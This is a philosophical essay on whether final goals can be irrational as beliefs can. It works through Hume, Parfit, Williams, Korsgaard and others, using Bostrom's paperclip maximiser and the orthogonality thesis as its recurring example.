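# Rational constraints on final goals and on beliefs

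## What it would mean for a goal to be irrational in the way a belief can be

Rational constraints on final goals, if there are any, are standards of reason for what a person or a machine wants for its own sake. Almost everyone accepts that there are standards of this kind for beliefs. Someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese seems to be making a mistake of reason, and people who know about lunar rock can show him where he goes wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether goals can be mistaken in a similar way. Writers on artificial intelligence discuss the question using the example of a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could have accurate beliefs about the moon, steel production and the people who want it to stop. The dispute is over whether it would still be making a mistake and, if so, whether the mistake would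 be of the same kind as believing that the moon is made of cheese.

### Goals, means and the senses of "rational"

Many of people's goals are instrumental, meaning that people want them because they help to achieve something else. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines wanting to go to a library only to meet a beautiful librarian. If a friend makes the introduction somewhere else, no desire remains unfulfilled, even though nobody has gone to the library. A final goal, sometimes called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake.

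Nobody disputes that instrumental goals can be irrational. A man who sets out for the library when he knows it is shut is being irrational by his own standards. The dispute is about final goals, especially arbitrary ones that nothing seems to recommend. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines artificial minds that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi without end, or maximising the number of paperclips. The paperclip example works only if making paperclips is a final goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supposes that an alien credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People who then started making paperclips would be acting sensibly, because they would be doing it for the wealth, whereas the paperclip maximiser wants paperclips for their own sake.

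"Rational" has several meanings, and the question changes with each. The narrowest is instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says a person has to the extent that she adopts suitable means to her ends. The entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are coherent. He ought to press it on theories that derive what he ought to do from his desires, but presumably ought not to on theories that derive it from what has value independently of them.

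The madman is structurally rational but seems to lack substantive rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own attitudes, whatever their content. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are for a belief, a goal or an act. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, separate the two with the example of Tom, who believes that he is Superman, against all his evidence, and that Superman can fly. Suppose Tom has tried to fly, failed, and now believes that he can't. His evidence supports this new belief, but his three beliefs cannot all be true. Tom's brother Tim also thinks that he is Superman, and concludes that he can fly. Both brothers lack substantive rationality, and Tim's beliefs fit the evidence even less well than Tom's, but Tim is more structurally rational because his beliefs are more consistent.

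An observer can judge coherence while knowing very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but both can see that the pair is incoherent without knowing anything about his circumstances. The same verdict would hold for any other pair of beliefs with that form. The goal of maximising paperclips has the same form as the goal of maximising happiness, so both pass a coherence test that looks at each goal in isolation. To show that a paperclip maximiser is incoherent, a critic must find something else in its mind that conflicts with its goal.

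Substantive rationality looks more promising for the critic, since it does concern content. Fogal and Worsnip apply it to intentions as well as beliefs. In their example, Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although the counting brings her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could put to better use. They find it natural to call her irrational, but the case does not quite show that a final goal can be irrational. Talia presumably wants other things from her afternoons, so a philosopher who thinks final goals are never rational or irrational can say that she is serving her own ends badly. That criticism would not apply to the paperclip maximiser, which has no other ends.

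Some philosophers, including John Broome, identify rationality with coherence and treat what people have reason to want as a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view is much less popular in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, than in work on practical reason. Epistemologists generally hold that a person who fails to respond to his evidence is irrational, however well his beliefs cohere. Much of the disagreement about paperclips comes from this difference. Either beliefs and goals differ in a way that justifies treating them differently, or philosophers have usually held one of them to a standard that is too strict or too loose.

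### Four ways a belief can fail

Comparing a strange goal to a false belief is ambiguous, because a false belief need not be irrational. The standard illustration is a brain in a vat. In the version in *Reliabilism and Brains in Vats*, a brain floats in nutritious liquid while a supercomputer supplies its experiences, so that it seems to the subject that she has a body. She is wrong about nearly everything around her. An older story has a demon in place of the computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* reports that most epistemologists who have discussed it share the intuition that the victim's beliefs are no less justified than those of an undeceived person with the same experiences. A minority disagrees, but few philosophers call the victim irrational. Sutton, one of the dissenters, distinguishes justified belief from rational belief, so he can hold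 that her beliefs are less justified without having to call her irrational. A small child who believes that the moon is made of cheese because her trusted parents told her so is in a similar position.

A final goal does not describe the world, so it has no obvious way of being false; Hume rested his case on this. The nearest uncontroversial counterpart is an instrumental goal that depends on a false belief. Fogal and Worsnip use Bernard Williams's example of someone who believes a glass of petrol is gin and tonic. In one version, a barman has served it to him as the drink he ordered, and it looks and smells right. Wanting to drink it is a mistake, but a reasonable one. Normative realists hold that there are truths about what we have reason to do or want that do not depend on our attitudes. If they are right, a person could also make a reasonable mistake about a final goal, by wanting the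 wrong thing for its own sake when all the considerations available to him favoured it. The same gap between reasons and rationality is familiar for acts. Parfit (2001) considers a dangerous treatment that would in fact save your life, though you do not know this. You have most reason to take it, but it would be irrational to do so.

In the other version of the petrol case, the glass stands in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol, but the drinker believes despite this evidence that it holds gin and tonic. His belief is irrational as well as false. It would be irrational even if it fitted everything else he thought, and even if the glass happened to contain gin. An adult who believes today that the moon is made of cheese has usually failed in the same way. For a final goal to fail like this, there would have to be considerations that count for and against wanting something for its own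 sake, as evidence counts for and against believing something. Hume's followers and Parfit disagree mainly about whether there are any such considerations.

Of the ways a belief can be irrational, incoherence is the easiest to apply to goals. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone has a credence of 0.75 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.30 that it will not, their credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.05 instead of 1. Preferences can be incoherent in a similar way. Parfit gives the case of someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each preference might be harmless by itself, but the three are irrational together.

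Some beliefs come from an odd prior, which is the set of credences an agent has before taking account of a given body of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes researchers who have seen a hundred ravens, all black, and ask how confident they should be that the next one will be black. The basic Bayesian rules require them to have coherent credences, drop every possibility that the observations exclude, and scale up the rest in proportion. The answer still depends on their prior. Some coherent priors are counterinductive. A researcher who starts with one expects the future to go against the pattern of the past, so each black raven he sees makes him less confident that the next will be black. By his own reckoning, he isn't ignoring the evidence. With a suitable prior, someone who believes the moon is made of cheese could likewise examine any amount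 of lunar rock without changing his mind. A final goal is also a starting point, from which an agent reasons towards means, so the prior is the kind of belief it most resembles.

| How a belief can fail | Example | Is there a counterpart for goals? |
|---|---|---|
| False yet reasonable | A brain in a vat believes that it has a body | For instrumental goals, yes: wanting to drink well-disguised petrol. For final goals, only if there are truths about what is worth wanting |
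| Against the evidence | A man believes that a glass smelling of petrol holds gin | Disputed: it requires reasons for and against final goals |
| Incoherent with other beliefs | Credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain | Yes: preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X |
| The product of an odd prior | Each black raven lowers confidence that the next will be black | Yes, as a starting point; philosophers dispute whether oddness is a fault in either case |

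Of the ways a belief can be irrational, only incoherence has an undisputed counterpart among final goals. Writers usually describe the paperclip maximiser as consistently pursuing a single goal, so anyone who thinks it is irrational must either find a hidden incoherence or show that a final goal can be unreasonable in its content.

### Future-Tuesday indifference and the orthogonality thesis

Parfit describes a man whose beliefs are not mistaken but whose pattern of concern is strange. The man is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, even though he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way once Tuesday comes.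 He knows that Tuesday's operation will be more painful, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. His indifference is simply a fact about him and doesn't rest on any further belief.

This pattern is called future-Tuesday indifference. Parfit holds that it is irrational because the fact that an agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He uses "irrational" broadly, to mean open to rational criticism, and he thinks such criticism comes in degrees.

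Bostrom quotes the case but gives no verdict on it. His subject is what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" refers to the axes of a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and that giving a machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

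Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. This is roughly instrumental rationality, but he avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something "normatively thicker" that includes standards for goals. A man with future-Tuesday indifference could foresee the consequences of every option and arrange his operations with perfect efficiency. He would then be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, so his case doesn't refute the thesis, whether or not Parfit is right about him.

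This definition treats beliefs and final goals differently from the outset. Prediction depends on beliefs, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs about the moon will predict less well and to that extent count as less intelligent. No final goal makes an agent count as less intelligent in the same direct way. This asymmetry comes from how Bostrom chose to define intelligence, so it isn't evidence that rationality constrains beliefs but not final goals.

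The normative question of whether a final goal is irrational is separate from the descriptive question of whether a highly capable agent could have it. A person can consistently hold that future-Tuesday indifference is a clear failure of reason and that a brilliant planner could have it. Bostrom cares mainly about the descriptive question, because he wants to know what different kinds of systems would do, and a machine that falls short of some standard of reason may still be very powerful.

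It is easy to confuse whether a goal is irrational with whether an intelligent agent would give it up. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, claims that a fully rational hedonist would come to care about his pains equally across days. He infers that a vastly intelligent machine would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing, and would stop pursuing them. The inference may be sound, but it needs two further premises that don't follow from the goal's irrationality: that enough intelligence brings the ability to recognise which goals are worth having, and that the machine would act on what it recognised.

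The opposite inference also fails. Even if an extremely capable paperclip maximiser is possible, it does not follow that its goal is beyond rational criticism. The same essay gives the example of clever creationists, whose existence does not show that creationism is a reasonable belief.

### Four answers to the normative question

Hume held that reason judges beliefs but never final goals. Nesov and Davis defend a version of this view for decision theory in *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*. On their view, rationality places no constraint on an agent's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents its preferences, unless the agent's wants are inconsistent or it is mistaken about what they are. Parfit holds that some final goals are as unreasonable as some beliefs, because there are reasons for caring about things just as there are reasons for believing them. Other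 philosophers agree that strange goals are irrational but think that coherence alone is enough to rule them out, without appealing to reasons independent of the agent's attitudes. The remaining answer is that starting beliefs, or priors, are as free as final goals. It draws on the subjective Bayesians, who permit every coherent prior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On this view, someone whose prior leads him to believe that the moon is made of cheese is no more irrational than the paperclip maximiser.

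## The view that reason judges beliefs but not final goals

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacks the idea that a good life is a contest between reason and passion which reason ought to win. By "passions" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger, so the word covers final goals. He gives two arguments that reason and passion can never really conflict, one about what moves people to act and the other about what can be true or false.

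### Hume's two arguments

According to Hume, reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, or draws on experience to learn what causes what. Neither form moves anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect will not be moved by learning that one causes the other. Hume infers that reason cannot hold a desire back either, since only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason produces none. This is why he calls reason the "slave of the passions".

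This first argument is about psychology. Even if it is sound, a desire might still be unreasonable, though reasoning couldn't change it. The argument matters more for the descriptive question about capable machines. Bostrom points out that it would remove one objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would form beliefs about what is good and that these beliefs would produce new motives by themselves. He adds that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, because a machine with a strong enough standing desire could keep pursuing its goal even if beliefs sometimes motivate.

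Hume's argument about truth bears directly on whether a goal can be irrational. He holds that something is contrary to reason only when it conflicts with the truth, which it can do only by misrepresenting things. A belief can do this because it is a kind of copy, which may not match the original, but a passion is an "original existence" and copies nothing. When Hume is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Since a passion represents nothing, it cannot be false and therefore cannot be contrary to reason.

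Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads a person to choose means that won't achieve what he wants. If he longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and someone convinces him that it isn't, the longing stops. Even then, Hume faults the judgment, not the passion. Where there is no false judgment, there is nothing for reason to criticise, so on his view a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not being unreasonable.

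He also explains why people think otherwise. Some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, usually disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. A Humean can say that people make the same mistake about the paperclip maximiser. On this view, its goal conflicts with nearly everything they calmly care about, and they mistake their disapproval for a discovery that the machine has reasoned badly.

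The comparison with height is the weak step in Hume's argument. Being tall is not about anything, but people are usually angry with someone about something, and the paperclip maximiser wants there to be more paperclips. Its goal represents a possible state of the world, just as a belief does. Modern Humeans generally accept this and argue that goals differ from beliefs in some other way.

### Direction of fit

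People who hold this view usually draw on a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man comes out with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot fix it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. The list and the record might contain the same words, but they differ in what has to change when the words and the shopping do not match. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs, like the detective's record, should change to match the world, while desires, like the shopping list, lead people to change the world.

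Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), distinguishes beliefs from desires by what they tend to do. A person's belief that there is milk in the fridge tends to disappear when he looks inside and sees none. A desire that there be milk tends to survive the same sight and disposes him to go and buy some. On this account, a man who believes that the moon is made of cheese and then examines lunar rock has evidence that he is mistaken. A paperclip maximiser that surveys a planet without paperclips has no such evidence against its goal, and is disposed to make some.

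Philosophers dispute whether direction of fit distinguishes beliefs from desires. Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003) cites a paper by David Sobel and David Copp that challenges the whole approach. Smith's version describes a tendency of beliefs rather than a standard for them, so it cannot by itself explain why people who keep a belief despite everything they see are at fault.

If the distinction does hold, a goal is not mistaken merely because the world fails to match it. To conclude that a final goal cannot be contrary to reason in any way, a Humean also needs the premise that reason is concerned only with matching the world. Hume gets this premise from his definition of reason in the *Treatise* as "the discovery of truth or falshood", which Finlay quotes in *Against All Reason?*, a defence of Hume.

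That definition doesn't fit even ordinary judgments about belief well, since the brain in a vat has false beliefs without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example of John Broome's to show that people can also be irrational without believing anything false. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him.

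The Humean's best answer is that standards of evidence still depend on truth. People should follow the evidence because it indicates what is true, so a belief formed against the evidence fails a standard that comes from the purpose of belief. A single final goal has no comparable purpose. An instrumental goal serves some further goal, but wanting paperclips for their own sake isn't supposed to achieve anything beyond paperclips. Anyone who thinks that such a goal can fail a standard has to say what the standard is. The usual candidate is value, or the reasons for wanting things, and Hume's argument does not show that there are no such reasons. Direction of fit therefore establishes that truth is not the standard for final goals, but leaves open whether they have another one.

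Desires may also be the wrong thing to compare with beliefs. Wallace (2001) argues that the practical counterpart of a belief is a choice or decision. He still finds a contrast, since he thinks people can commit themselves to ends they do not really endorse, whereas believing something carries a normative commitment that choosing lacks. This difference in what people commit themselves to does not settle whether they had reason to choose something else.

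### How a Humean can criticise a goal

Humeans do not have to approve of every desire a person has. Hubin, who defends a view of this kind, gives the example of gullible Gil. Gil wants the attention of Gwendolyn, who likes muscular men, so he wants to buy a bodybuilding course that will not give him muscles. His desire for the course derives from a more basic desire and a false belief, so it gives him no reason to buy it. People who trace their desires back in this way eventually reach basic desires, which do not derive from any others. Hubin allows that these may be immoral or imprudent, and that a person may have instrumental reasons to get rid of one, but he denies that they can be irrational in themselves.

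Other philosophers in this tradition have tried to test even basic desires by asking whether a person would keep them under better conditions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings all the relevant available information to mind, vividly and at the right moments. Nobody may use rewards, prestige or evaluative language to influence the result. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would fade. Brandt had in mind desires that people acquire through some accident of learning. A man who craves far more money than he could use because he grew up poor might lose the craving once he fully takes in that he is no longer poor.

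A paperclip maximiser can pass this test. Suppose it learns everything about steel, about how people will suffer when it turns their cities into factories, and about the programmer's mistake that gave it its goal. The information about steel will change its plans. The rest will change its goal only if the machine responds to suffering or to the fact that the goal arose by accident, and a machine can be a paperclip maximiser without responding to either. The craving for money fades because an old association produced it and new experience can weaken that association, but a goal that a designer has built in need not depend on any association.

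Some harmless desires also fail the test. Hubin describes a woman who loves the taste of tripe but would never want it again if she vividly pictured where it comes from. She has no principled objection to eating stomach lining; she is just squeamish. It seems wrong to conclude that she has no reason to eat tripe now. If losing a desire under full information need not show that anything was wrong with it, then a machine's losing interest in paperclips during Brandt's procedure would not by itself show that the interest was irrational.

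In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams calls everything that can motivate a person their subjective motivational set, including loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things, as well as ordinary desires. He holds that someone has a reason to do something only if they could become motivated to do it by deliberating from what is already in this set, after correcting false beliefs. Williams later called such a path a sound deliberative route.

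Williams thinks deliberation involves much more than finding means to an end. People work out how to fit several projects together in time, decide which of two conflicting concerns matters more to them, and settle what would count as an entertaining evening. They also use their imagination, and someone who pictures in detail what he has been hoping for may stop wanting it. Williams accepts that no sharp line separates this kind of reasoning from inspiration or conversion.

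Williams insists, however, that deliberation has to start from something in the person's existing motivational set. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks Owen has no reason to enlist if nothing in his motivational set could lead him to do so. The family of a man in that position can call him selfish or inconsiderate, and sometimes they will be right, but Williams says it is "bluff" to call him irrational as well.

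The paperclip maximiser's set has one member. The machine can deliberate about where to mine and when to build, and perhaps about what counts as a paperclip. But it cares about nothing except paperclips, so it has nothing to weigh them against, and picturing a planet covered in them would not make it recoil. No sound deliberative route leads it away from its goal. A human who announced the same goal would probably find reasons against it, since he would also want company, rest and a good opinion of himself, and the goal would soon conflict with these. People may be confident that the goal is irrational partly because they imagine a human with it.

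### Korsgaard's objection

Humeans who hold that people ought to take the means to their ends seem to have already accepted one requirement of reason. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks where this requirement gets its authority and concludes that nobody could be required to take the means to an end unless some ends were themselves required.

Suppose a man decides to have a rotten tooth treated, but on the day stays at home out of fear. If his end is whatever he wants most at the time, then his end is now to avoid the dentist, and he has not broken the rule that one should take the means to one's ends. A critic who says he has failed must hold that he still had a reason to get the treatment when he no longer felt like going. Korsgaard thinks only a norm about ends can provide that reason. She derives such norms from what it is to will anything at all, so her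 account belongs with attempts to draw limits on goals from coherence.

Finlay describes a related charge from several of Hume's critics. They argue that the rule about means applies to everyone, whatever they want, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. Once a Humean accepts one rule of this kind, they say, he has no principled ground for ruling out others, including moral ones. Supposing that everyone also has a desire to take the means to their ends doesn't help, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who fails to act on his ends would fail to act on that desire too.

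Finlay responds by giving up the rule. He thinks that a genuine command of reason must be one that people could break and that it is evidently reasonable to expect them to follow, and he argues that no version of the rule meets both conditions. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and finds that he could get one only by stealing it, reason surely does not require him to steal, so the rule must let him give up the end instead. But suppose someone who values world peace comes to believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about. On this version of the rule, he must either pursue the slaughter or stop valuing peace, and it is not reasonable to demand either. Replacing "valuing" with "willing" avoids this problem, but then it is unclear whether anyone can truly will an end while refusing what he believes are the necessary means. The encyclopedia lists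 Finlay among the philosophers who think that this is impossible. He therefore has to say that the man on the windowsill does not really intend to live, which is hard to believe.

A less drastic reply keeps the rule and treats it as a standard of consistency. The encyclopedia describes a proposal on which the man on the windowsill is at fault because his attitudes cannot all succeed. He intends to survive, and he believes he will survive only if he intends to go through the window. If that belief is true and he lacks the second intention, he will not survive. This explanation also applies to a poisoner who will not buy poison, and it does not require any end to be worth having. Wallace likewise explains the rule's force without assuming that people endorse the ends it applies to.

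This seems to be a good answer to Korsgaard, but it changes the view. A Humean who gives it has agreed that intentions can be contrary to reason even when no belief is false, which Hume denied. The Humean can still make the narrower claim that reason judges beliefs and combinations of attitudes, but not a final goal taken alone. The paperclip maximiser still meets this standard, since it takes the means to its end. If Korsgaard were right, there would be some end the machine ought to have, but her conclusion would leave open which one. Either way, the machine would go on taking the means to paperclips, if that is how it works.

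### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn (1993) attacked the assumption that a desire gives its owner a reason to act. He imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man does not want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. He sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn thought that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh.

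The case is awkward for any Humean who describes desires as Smith does. When the man sees that a radio is off, his state persists and disposes him to turn it on, so it appears to be a desire. If it gives him no reason to do so, then something else must explain why ordinary desires give people reasons. Quinn suggests that people see something good in what they want, and they can be wrong about what is good. The paperclip maximiser, as people usually describe it, resembles the radio man but has a much more ambitious goal.

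One reply is that the radio man doesn't have a real desire, because wanting something also involves taking pleasure in the thought of it and displeasure in the thought of its absence. If he delighted in the idea of every radio playing, he would seem to have some small reason to turn them on. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and was prepared to say that the good for this man is counting them. But if the paperclip maximiser feels nothing, it has no desires in this richer sense, and so on this view it has no reason to make paperclips.

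Hubin defends bare desires more directly. He imagines walking home in the rain from a formal occasion and having a whim to take off his shoes and stamp through the puddles. If this would not interfere with anything else he wants, it seems odd to deny that he has a reason to do it, and just as odd to insist that the reason must come from some deeper value such as *joie de vivre*. Someone on a cliff edge may feel an urge to step off that seems to give them no reason to do so. Hubin suggests that the urge may give a weak reason hidden by much stronger ones, as a powerful propeller would hide the effect of a weak one pushing the other way. He makes an exception for desires that a person regards as alien, such as an unwilling addict's craving. These can be strong and still give no reason, because they conflict with the person's own values. The radio man might well regard his urge as alien, but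 the paperclip maximiser could not regard its goal that way, because it has no other values for the goal to conflict with.

Even if Quinn is right, the maximiser's goal may not be irrational. His argument would show that the machine has no reason to make paperclips, but not that it has a reason to stop wanting them. This difference hardly matters for beliefs, because a man with no evidence that the moon is made of cheese is already at fault for believing it. If final goals need support in the same way, a goal with nothing to recommend it is irrational for that reason alone. But if people may want whatever they like unless something counts against it, as the puddles suggest, a critic who relies on Quinn's argument still has to find a reason against wanting paperclips.

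## The view that some final goals are as unreasonable as some beliefs

Parfit rejects Hume's assumption that reason deals only with what is true or false. He argues that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be at fault without any false belief behind it. He thinks it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He imagines a person who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time, knowing that he won't enjoy it, feel less guilty because of it or benefit from it in any other way.

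Parfit considers fewer desires irrational than this standard might suggest. In his view, people who love cold showers are no more or less rational than people who hate them, and the same goes for those who cannot bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. Even a couple who leap off a cliff at the height of their ecstasy, because they want their lives to end at the best point, are not clearly irrational. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who, for no reason, wants there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. A desire can therefore be very odd without being irrational, and someone who just liked the idea of a great many paperclips might be no less rational than the person who wants parsley on the moon.

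### Why the day of the week is no reason

Parfit thinks that people are most clearly open to criticism for their preferences between pains. Finding a sensation painful is neither rational nor irrational. But if a person knows that one ordeal will hurt him more than another and still prefers it, he needs a justification, such as a belief that he ought to do penance or that greater suffering will make him wiser. The man with future-Tuesday indifference can offer only the day of the week. Since that doesn't make Tuesday's agony hurt any less, he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

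*Interview with Derek Parfit* (Parfit, 1995) states this argument's two claims separately. The first is that the day of the week is no reason to prefer the agony, and the second is that the fact that the agony would be much worse is a reason not to prefer it. A Humean can accept the first claim, since he doesn't think people need reasons for their basic preferences, but the second conflicts with his view.

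Sharon Street, who has thought about this man at length, denies that he is irrational. Some readers may also object that nobody is like him, so they can't trust their reaction to him. Parfit responds with cruder versions of attitudes that many people have. One man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that. He would therefore choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks eleven months from now. Another man gives generously when a flood hits people less than a mile from his home, but cares little about victims a quarter of a mile further away. Many people care more about the near future or their own community, and perhaps they can defend doing so. But these two men's concern drops sharply at a line beyond which the suffering itself is no different.

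The examples support less than they may seem to. In each case the man already cares about suffering on one side of an arbitrary line, so his critic need only ask him to treat like cases alike. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, points out that this is a demand on combinations of desires, and that a sophisticated Humean can accept it while denying that any single desire is irrational. Michael Smith thinks a requirement of coherence is enough to explain what is wrong with the man. But the paperclip maximiser draws no arbitrary line, because it is indifferent to all suffering. Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. To condemn the maximiser's goal as irrational in *Reasons and Persons*, he has to say that paperclips are in no respect worth wanting for their own sake, and his tolerance of the desire for parsley on the moon makes that harder to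 show.

### The agony argument

The man could make his concerns less arbitrary by ceasing to care about future agony on any day. As Chappell observes, this would make him more consistent, but it hardly seems an improvement. His fault would then seem to be that he doesn't care about agony at all until it arrives. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit uses this thought to argue against desire-based theories, such as Hubin's and Williams's, on which all reasons for acting come from a person's desires.

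Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument in two premises: everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and desire-based theories cannot account for this reason. If both are true, desire-based theories are false. Sobel sees why Parfit chose agony as his example instead of morality. Many Humeans will say that a person who doesn't care about morality has no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that someone has no reason to avoid being burnt or whipped.

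The second premise depends on which desires the theories count, namely those a person has now, or would have now if he knew the facts and deliberated well. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit describes a smoker who does not care about her further future and still would not care after informed deliberation. If she gets lung cancer, it will frustrate many of her strongest desires, but she does not have those desires yet. So on a desire-based theory, she has no reason to stop smoking. Such a theory also implies that a coherent and well-informed person might have no reason to avoid future agony, which Parfit finds incredible.

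Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid agony but thinks a desire-based theory can explain why. According to Chappell, he suggests adding the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. When the agony comes, the man will want it to stop, and this later desire gives him a reason to act today. Sobel also questions Parfit's distinction between desiring something and liking or disliking a sensation. Parfit holds that agony is bad because the sufferer intensely dislikes the sensation, and that nobody has reasons for such dislikes. If disliking a sensation is a kind of desire, then even on Parfit's view the badness of agony depends on a desire that we cannot assess as rational or irrational. This desire would also be unusually well informed, since the sufferer knows exactly what the sensation is like.

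Chappell first replies that the new principle departs from the kind of theory Williams defended, because it lets a person's future desires give him reasons that he could not reach by deliberating from what he cares about now. Parfit similarly says that anyone who thinks the smoker's future desires give her a reason to stop has already abandoned the desire-based view. Chappell's second reply is that the principle explains only why people have a reason to act, not why they have a reason to want to avoid agony. If someone will have an equally strong desire to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it, the principle treats that desire the same way.

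Parfit says in *Responses* that his main objection to desire-based theories applies to people who do want to avoid agony, not just to the rare person who doesn't. These people remember what being burnt was like, and a desire-based theory implies that this memory gives them no reason to want to avoid being burnt again. Julia Markovits, whom he is answering, suggests that coherence can justify a desire, as some philosophers think it justifies a belief. Parfit objects that beliefs conflict when they cannot both be true, whereas desires conflict when they cannot both be fulfilled. A rescuer who can't both save one person's life and save another person from blindness is not at all irrational to want both. He also thinks that the reason for wanting to avoid agony is what agony is like, not how neatly a person's desires fit together.

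Sobel's principle seems to answer much of the worry about acts, but it makes desire-based theories less simple. The claim about wanting is harder to assess. A Humean can say that pain makes people want it to stop and that this desire needs no further justification. Someone who finds it obvious that agony is worth avoiding will think the Humean has left out the most important fact about agony. It is hard to see what either could say to convince the other.

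Even if Parfit's best argument, the agony argument, succeeds, it concerns people's reasons to avoid their own agony. A paperclip maximiser that cannot suffer has no future agony to avoid. To condemn its goal, Parfit also needs the claim that other people's agony gives everyone a reason to care. This is a natural next step, because agony feels just as bad whoever is feeling it. But in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit leaves open whether a person has a reason to help someone whose needs mean nothing to him, and calls the question controversial.

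### Facts about the thing wanted

Parfit's alternative to desire-based theories starts by distinguishing two kinds of reasons for having a desire. *Object-given* reasons come from facts about the thing wanted, and *state-given* reasons come from facts about having the desire. Suppose a woman wants her friend's suffering to end. The nature of the suffering gives her an object-given reason to want this. If her friend would also take comfort from knowing that she wants it, she has a state-given reason as well.

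When people call a belief or a goal unreasonable, they usually mean that facts about its object don't support it. Suppose a millionaire offers a man a fortune to believe that the moon is made of cheese. The money may be a good reason for the man to make himself believe it, perhaps by visiting a hypnotist, but it is not evidence about the moon. Similarly, if the millionaire paid him to want paperclips for their own sake, he would have a reason to acquire the desire, but paperclips would be no more worth wanting.

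On desire-based theories, a person cannot have object-given reasons to want something for its own sake. Any such reason would have to come from one of his desires. If he wanted something else that the thing would bring about, that desire would give him a reason to want the thing only as a means. If he wanted the thing itself, that desire would have to be a reason for having that same desire, which makes no sense. Parfit concludes that on these theories the difference between mild pain and agony cannot by itself give anyone a reason to prefer the mild pain.

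On his account, reasons for desires, like reasons for beliefs, are facts that count in favour of an attitude, and they apply to a person whatever that person wants. He thinks "counting in favour" can't be explained in other terms, since the phrase just means "being a reason for".

Reasons for beliefs and reasons for desires also differ, and the largest difference concerns truth. Lunar rock is a reason to believe that the moon is made of rock because it makes that belief likely to be true, and people can say what would make the belief true without mentioning reasons. The natural counterpart of truth for desires would be goodness, but Parfit is inclined to accept T. M. Scanlon's view that being good is just having features that give people reasons to want the thing. If that is right, the explanation of why the painfulness of agony is a reason to want to avoid it ends with what agony is like,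 and adding that agony is bad doesn't explain it further.

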